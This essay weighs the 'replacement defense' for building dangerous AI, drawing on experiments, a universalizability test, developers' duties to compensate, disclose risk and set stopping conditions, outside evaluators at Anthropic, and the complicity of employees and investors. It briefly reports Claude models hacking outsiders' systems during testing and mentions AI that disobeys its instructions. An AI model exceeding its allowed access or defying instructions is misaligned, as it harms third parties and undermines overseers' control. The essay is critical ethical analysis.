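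Researchers disagree about whether a moral norm can stop people from using the replacement excuse. In an early version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that, across several experiments, people didn't use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act. When there was no norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. In the published version (2023), they say more cautiously that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues, however, found that people broke a norm they accepted. Perhaps a norm restrains people only while they expect others to follow it. That would fit the later experiment, in which traders held back after hearing that an earlier group had.

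Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to settle the disagreement with a survey of 2,369 people in Germany. Participants chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. For a randomly chosen fifth, one choice had real consequences, either a payment to them or a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, people who read statements like this made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing, and came to think that selfish choices were more common. If that happens outside surveys, a company that publicly offers the replacement defense may make its rivals more willing to use it too.

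People also consider replacement when they judge others. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked participants to imagine a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. They varied how many other villagers could have done each job and, in later experiments, how likely those villagers were to be available. If there are *n* possible replacements and each is available with probability *p*, the chance of finding one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As this chance rose, participants held the person who did the work less responsible. The first possible replacement made the biggest difference. In the first experiment, the fitted responsibility ratings fell from about 88 out of 100 for someone irreplaceable to about 60 for someone certain to have a replacement.

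Even by this measure, then, a replaceable person keeps about two thirds of the responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for blame, but they tested only good outcomes. They also found it when they asked about gears in a machine, some of which had spares. Nobody blames a gear, so the ratings probably measure how important a part seemed and not how wrongly anyone acted. (In *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, they explain that they didn't randomly assign participants to the villagers or the gears, so comparisons between the two are less reliable.)

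A related study suggests that people hold someone more responsible when their choice can influence others. *Responsibility for influencing others*, by Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, reports three experiments with 50 people each, two of them about club members voting on a proposal. On average, participants rated responsibility at 8.3 out of 10 for voters who knew that other members could see their vote, 7.9 for those who didn't know their vote was visible, and 7.6 for those who voted independently. When some members advised others before the vote, participants rated the advisers about a point higher than independent voters, whether or not the proposal passed. A leading AI company knows that its rivals are watching, so people might hold it more responsible for influencing them, even if they also hold it less responsible because others could replace it.

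### A rule that everyone could accept

An old test of a moral justification is whether everyone could accept a rule that allowed it. For the replacement defense, the rule might be that a developer may build dangerous AI if a less careful one would otherwise build it. Suppose five developers all follow this rule and know exactly how careful each of them is. The least careful developer can't build, because no less careful developer would take its place. The second least careful could point only to that one, which won't build, so it can't build either. The same reasoning applies to the other three in turn, so nobody builds.

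So the rule permits building only if somebody is breaking it, has misjudged the facts, or is building for another reason, as Decker would. Firm A's leaders can reply that a rule for a non-ideal world may differ from one for an ideal world. We accept a right of self-defense, for example, even though nobody would need it if everyone respected it. This reply is sound, so we can't reject the replacement defense merely because it would be useless in a better world.

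But a rule for a non-ideal world has to work for people who are honestly mistaken as well as people who are reckless. In practice, each developer would apply the rule using its own estimates, so the rule would permit a developer to build if it believes a less careful one otherwise would. All five could obey this rule and build, including the four that wrongly believe they are the most careful. The people at risk have a strong reason to reject it, because it would permit the whole race even if every developer was making those people less safe.

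A stricter rule might be acceptable. It would let a developer build only if people with no stake in the decision find that doing so would clearly lower the risk, and only until its rivals are ready to stop. Developers could object that no such judges have authority over all of them, and that a careful firm that waited for them would leave development to its rivals. The objection to waiting is fair, but a firm can ask independent experts to compare it with its rivals even if no government has appointed them.

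Such judges would use the same figures for Firm A and Firm B. They might let the more careful firm build because the other would build anyway, but they couldn't let both build on the grounds that each was more careful than its rival. If they found Firm A more careful, Firm B would have to stop. Firm A could then keep building only as long as Firm B, or another developer like it, refused to accept the decision.

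## What is still owed by those who go ahead

Suppose independent experts agree that Firm A's entry would cut everyone's risk of death from 18% to 8%, and that less harmful options would not work as well. Firm A may then build, but it would still owe something to the people it endangers.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone thinks the hiker may do this and should pay the owner afterwards. The usual explanation is that the hiker is justified in infringing the owner's rights, but the owner still has those rights and therefore has a claim on him. A skeptic could say the hiker owes the money only because it is fair that whoever benefits bears the cost. That reason would also apply to Firm A, which expects to benefit from endangering other people.

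If the hiker leaves without paying, he was right to break in but wrong not to pay. If the storm ends on the third day and he stays another week, burning the rest of the furniture, that week is unjustified. Similarly, Firm A can lose its permission to build by becoming careless or by prolonging the race. Even while it has permission, it owes people an honest account of the danger and some compensation for it.

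Firm A would have to pay this compensation in advance. Mowshowitz recounts that when Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October, he listed a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund among its costly choices. The gift may do a lot of good, but a donor decides how much to give and to whom, whereas the owner of the cabin can send a bill. If a developer means such a fund as compensation, the people at risk should have some say over it.

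### Care and speed

Firm A's leaders say they will be more careful than Firm B, but that standard is too low. In the original example, where entering cuts the risk only from 18% to 16%, Firm A's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and Firm B's has a 25% chance during the race. If Firm A let its own figure rise to 14%, it would still be much more careful than Firm B, but the total risk would be 18.4%, above the 18% if it had abstained. Leaders who compared themselves only with Firm B would probably not notice that entering had increased the risk.

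Firm A also has to limit how much it hurries Firm B, because making Firm B's system another five percentage points more dangerous would cancel the benefit of entering. For every major release or research project, Firm A should be able to explain why the gain in safety or influence is worth the extra haste it causes. If its only explanation is that it must keep up, it is no longer checking whether its argument for entering still holds.

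In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says Anthropic's own standard has shifted. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a team building research infrastructure, and wrote the letter three months after quitting. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push toward AI that improves itself. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has sped up the race in three ways: by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers models to copy, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

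Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Zarkesh credits the company with delaying a training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, but was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. A developer who relies on the replacement defense should instead require a strong case for speeding up.

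Speed might still be useful if it gave a developer time for safety work later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to make AI safe. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If CA23 is right, Anthropic would have hurried everyone else for years to gain a few weeks of safety work. Amodei, though, has denied that his strategy is to rush ahead of less careful developers.

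### Telling people about the danger

A developer who uses the replacement defense has admitted that AI might kill people. It can't use that admission to justify being the one to build, and then play down the danger to voters or customers. People who don't know about a risk can't object to it or vote for someone who would stop it. A company also gives up much less by speaking plainly than by pausing, so it has little excuse for not being plain about the danger.

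Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Amodei has failed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately, and the headline of Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) suggests how Coxon felt. Soares says Amodei came closest to answering when he called the chance that things go wrong "not all that high".

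That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The earlier figure may include disasters short of extinction, but most people would consider a 25% chance of such a disaster high.

Amodei gives a partial answer in his November essay. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what they and governments choose to do. That is true, but he could still have answered Cooper. A surgeon can tell a patient that he might die even though the risk depends on how carefully she operates. Amodei could give one estimate for careful development and another for careless.

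According to *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, several of his employees have been blunter, writing online that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within the next few years.

A company's statements to legislators matter even more, because legislators could stop it. After Claude models hacked outsiders' systems during testing, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked the letter back, and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. The original explanation may have been correct, but a company that asks for trust because it is careful should also give legislators the evidence against its own interpretation.

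*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". A warning can be sincere and also good for business, so it is more convincing when it harms the company. By that standard, Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe might be too large to insure counts in the company's favor, and Amodei's answer to Cooper counts against it.

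### Working to end the emergency

Soares says he is not sure whether it is permissible to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He doesn't know whether it matters that the builders earn billions of dollars. But he is confident that anyone who does this also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

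This argument is hard for Firm A's leaders to reject, because it starts from their own claim that building is acceptable only because Firm B would otherwise do something worse. If they believe that, they must also think everyone would be better off if neither firm were building. Other people have reason to end the race too, but Firm A has more, since it is endangering people and making money while the race continues. Similarly, we would soon stop excusing the hiker for burning the furniture if he had a working radio and didn't call for rescue because he was enjoying the cabin.

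"Everything in their power" is too demanding if taken literally. If Firm A spent its whole budget on campaigning, it would fall behind and leave the frontier to Firm B. This limits how much Firm A must spend on campaigning, but it must still accept a workable agreement that would end its lead and support laws that would bind both firms.

Anthropic has worked for regulation and called for a slowdown, as the replacement defense requires. But Mowshowitz lists several criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including one of a draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress. Calvin objected that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems. Amodei admitted that this too could have gone better, and his November proposal would leave states freer to act. The episode is still a warning that a developer can campaign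 for regulation while making itself harder to stop.

Zarkesh points out that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors, because it justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Judging OpenAI more charitably would make its own acceleration harder to justify. Individual employees feel the same pressure. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work once a source of pride might have made the world worse, and didn't recognize the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

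The traders in the vaccine experiment underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations, even though they had no motive to. If AI developers also underestimate how much their rivals care about safety, and need to believe those rivals are less careful to justify their own work, they may turn down the cooperation that would have made the replacement defense unnecessary.

Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies usually guard these figures, and OpenAI released them without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh sees this as a cooperative gesture and a possible basis for a shared speed limit. Perplexity loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on it. But every proposed limit will favor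 someone and rely on an imperfect measure, so a company that doesn't want the race to end could find a reasonable objection to each one. It would be easier to believe that Firm A wanted a slowdown if it had proposed one that required it to give up its lead.

### Saying in advance when to stop

Firm A should write down in advance what would justify stopping, because if it waits until a crisis to decide, a great deal of money and pride will be at stake. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely is better than nothing. But the condition depends on the company changing its own beliefs, which it has strong reasons not to do, and outsiders could not tell whether the condition had been met. Anthropic used to have a more definite commitment to pause, which it dropped in February.

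Firm A could instead name events that other people can observe. In the original example, it might promise to stop if independent evaluators estimated its own system's risk at above 13%, if Firm B accepted a verified halt, or if a developer at least as careful as Firm A was already keeping Firm B out of the lead. Karnofsky doubted that he could specify in advance all the circumstances that would call for a pause. He may be right, but Firm A can commit to stopping in the clear cases and use its judgment in the others.

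Employees can do this too. One early Anthropic employee keeps a written list of things that would make them quit and has promised not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. The list includes a severe or willful violation of the company's scaling policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, a critic asked why that didn't count as a violation. The employee might have a good answer, but any stopping condition that refers to the company's own rules has a weakness, because the company can change the rules instead of breaking them.

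Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the race and turn to advocacy, or to safety research it gives away. He wished he were more confident that the company would do this "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum". That momentum has probably grown since he wrote in 2025. Karpf noted in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. People who buy shares because of that potential market are unlikely to welcome a decision to drop out.

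### Letting outsiders check

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR roughly the same access as its employees. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It also says these evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

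A month earlier, when Amodei first proposed this, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not, because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with people from AI labs. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

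Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's reviewers called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, which they are unlikely to have written if they were merely protecting the company. But the reviewers can only report what they find, and if they concluded that Anthropic should stop, the company would still decide whether to stop.

The duty to let outsiders check can also conflict with the duty not to speed up the race, as it did when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This seems a fair compromise, though the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR admits often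 had several plausible interpretations.

A bigger problem is that evaluators inside one company can examine only part of the replacement defense. Evaluators at Anthropic, for example, can study how dangerous its models are, but not what its competitors would do if it abstained. In Firm A's case, the result depends most on whether Firm B would build and how dangerous its system would then be, and nobody can learn either by working at Firm A. To test the defense, evaluators would need similar access to both firms and permission to compare them. This would be possible if every frontier company admitted evaluators, as Amodei has asked them to do. A firm that let outsiders test its models but not examine its claims about rivals would leave the weakest part of its argument unchecked.

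### Working for a developer

Firm A's employees didn't decide to enter the race, but if entering was wrong, they may be complicit. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish committing a wrong together from contributing to a wrong that others commit. Firm A's leaders would be doing the first, and its payroll accountant the second. How bad a contribution is depends, in their view, on how serious the wrong is, how central the contribution is, how knowingly and freely the person makes it, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice overall, as it may be for aid workers who feed refugees in a camp that killers control.

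In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a joint project is accountable for what the group does, even if it would have done the same without her. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and hardly any made a difference alone. On this view, an engineer at Firm A can't clear herself by saying that the firm would have hired someone else, because that is the same no-difference claim with a job applicant in place of Firm B.

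If Firm A is justified in building, its engineers are not complicit in a wrong by helping. The case is harder if the firm should never have entered. In the version of the example where the firms are closer in safety, Firm A's entry raises the total risk from 13.5% to 14%. A safety researcher who then cuts the danger of Firm A's own system from 10% to 9% brings the total down to 13.4%. She is helping a firm that acts wrongly, but she makes everyone safer than they would be if she resigned and nobody else did the work. If a colleague instead raises Firm A's chance of finishing first from 60% to 61%, and Firm B responds by rushing, which raises its risk from 20% to 20.5%, the total rises from 14% to about 14.1%. So whether an employee can use the firm's defense, or has a better one, depends a lot on her job.

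Carlsmith took a job of the first kind. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was leaving after nearly seven years to help design Claude's character. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in humanity's extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chose to work there should face this directly. He also thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

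Carlsmith gave two arguments for joining Anthropic anyway. First, he believed that Anthropic did more good than harm, because frontier companies can do some valuable things that others can't and Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He felt worse about the AI field when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was less sure than he would have liked. Second, he thought he might be right to work there if his own work did good, even if the company did more harm than good. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he considered worse than Anthropic, and he thought they were acting rightly by deontological standards as well as by results.

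These views are consistent. A doctor can think boxing should be illegal and still treat boxers at ringside, although her presence may make the fights look more respectable. Carlsmith similarly worried that people would take his decision as a sign they could trust the company. He also granted that the worst dangers may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, in which case writing better instructions would help less.

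He took some precautions that other employees could copy. He agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he could write freely about AI, but would need approval for anything about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and promised that if he decided joining had been a mistake, he would admit it and leave. But his case still depends on estimates of the company's effect on the world, and Zarkesh, after nearly two years there, found its overall effect hard to justify.

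### What the employee believes

Some people defend AI workers by saying a constraint applies to them only if they believe their company is likely to cause great harm. On this view, deontologists care about what people intend, and someone who sincerely thinks she is making a safe product doesn't intend to gamble with anyone's life. Critics who think she is wrong about the danger should argue with her about that, rather than accuse her of violating a constraint that would bind her only if she shared their beliefs.

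This is partly right. She is less to blame than a colleague who expects a catastrophe and carries on. But her beliefs can't be all that matters. Suppose a man points a revolver at someone asleep and pulls the trigger. He sincerely assumes it is empty, but he never looked. He didn't knowingly take a risk, but he took far too little care with another person's life.

Critics accuse many AI workers of much the same thing, which they call willful ignorance. These workers are intelligent, have usually heard the arguments about extinction, and work for chief executives who acknowledge the danger. The critics add that someone who works hard for a fraudulent company has some responsibility to help its victims, even if she never knew about the fraud.

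The charge of willful ignorance is fair against an engineer who avoids the question because she likes her job, but not against everyone who disagrees with the warnings. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, and an engineer who reached that conclusion after studying the evidence might be mistaken without being willfully ignorant. She would need to have studied it more carefully than she would for an ordinary job, given how much harm she might do if she were wrong.

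In any case, neither she nor her employer could combine this reply with the replacement defense, because that defense starts by admitting the danger. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thinks the work reduces the risk of extinction, but also sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. That person may have a justification, but can't claim to be unaware of the danger.

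### Investing in a developer

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worries about extinction from AI, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. He denies that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He says that prominent AI founders raise funds easily, and that Anthropic could have raised a similar amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He believes its founders preferred investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their strategy. He also spends his proceeds on AI safety, and argues that his investments will give him the most to donate if AI advances quickly, when donations will matter most.

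In one respect, this is a better replacement argument than a developer's, because one investor's money is as good as another's. Tallinn could be replaced even more easily than Shell could as a reseller of fuel. Giving the proceeds away also partly answers the suspicion that he is endangering people for profit. But on Kutz's view he is still a participant, and the benefit of his donations depends on how well they work. Tallinn admits he is unsure whether such efforts do more good than harm.

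Tallinn also accepts one criticism as fair, at least under some theories of rational choice. If many people reason as he does, each should perhaps choose as though deciding for all of them, and a refusal by every investor who worried about AI might have mattered more than his alone. His support may also have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees, and he hesitated because investing would signal approval. Someone else who turned down the chance to invest cited the same concern, along with the fear of becoming biased in Anthropic's favor. Tallinn still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

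An investor who goes ahead takes on some of the developer's duties. He should disclose his financial interest when he talks about the company and use his influence to hold it to its promises. A reader of Carlsmith's announcement asked whether, if Amodei tried to leave the race, investors would replace him with someone who would maximize profits. Investors who share Tallinn's worries could promise publicly, while their shares are still valuable, to use whatever votes they have to support Amodei in that case.
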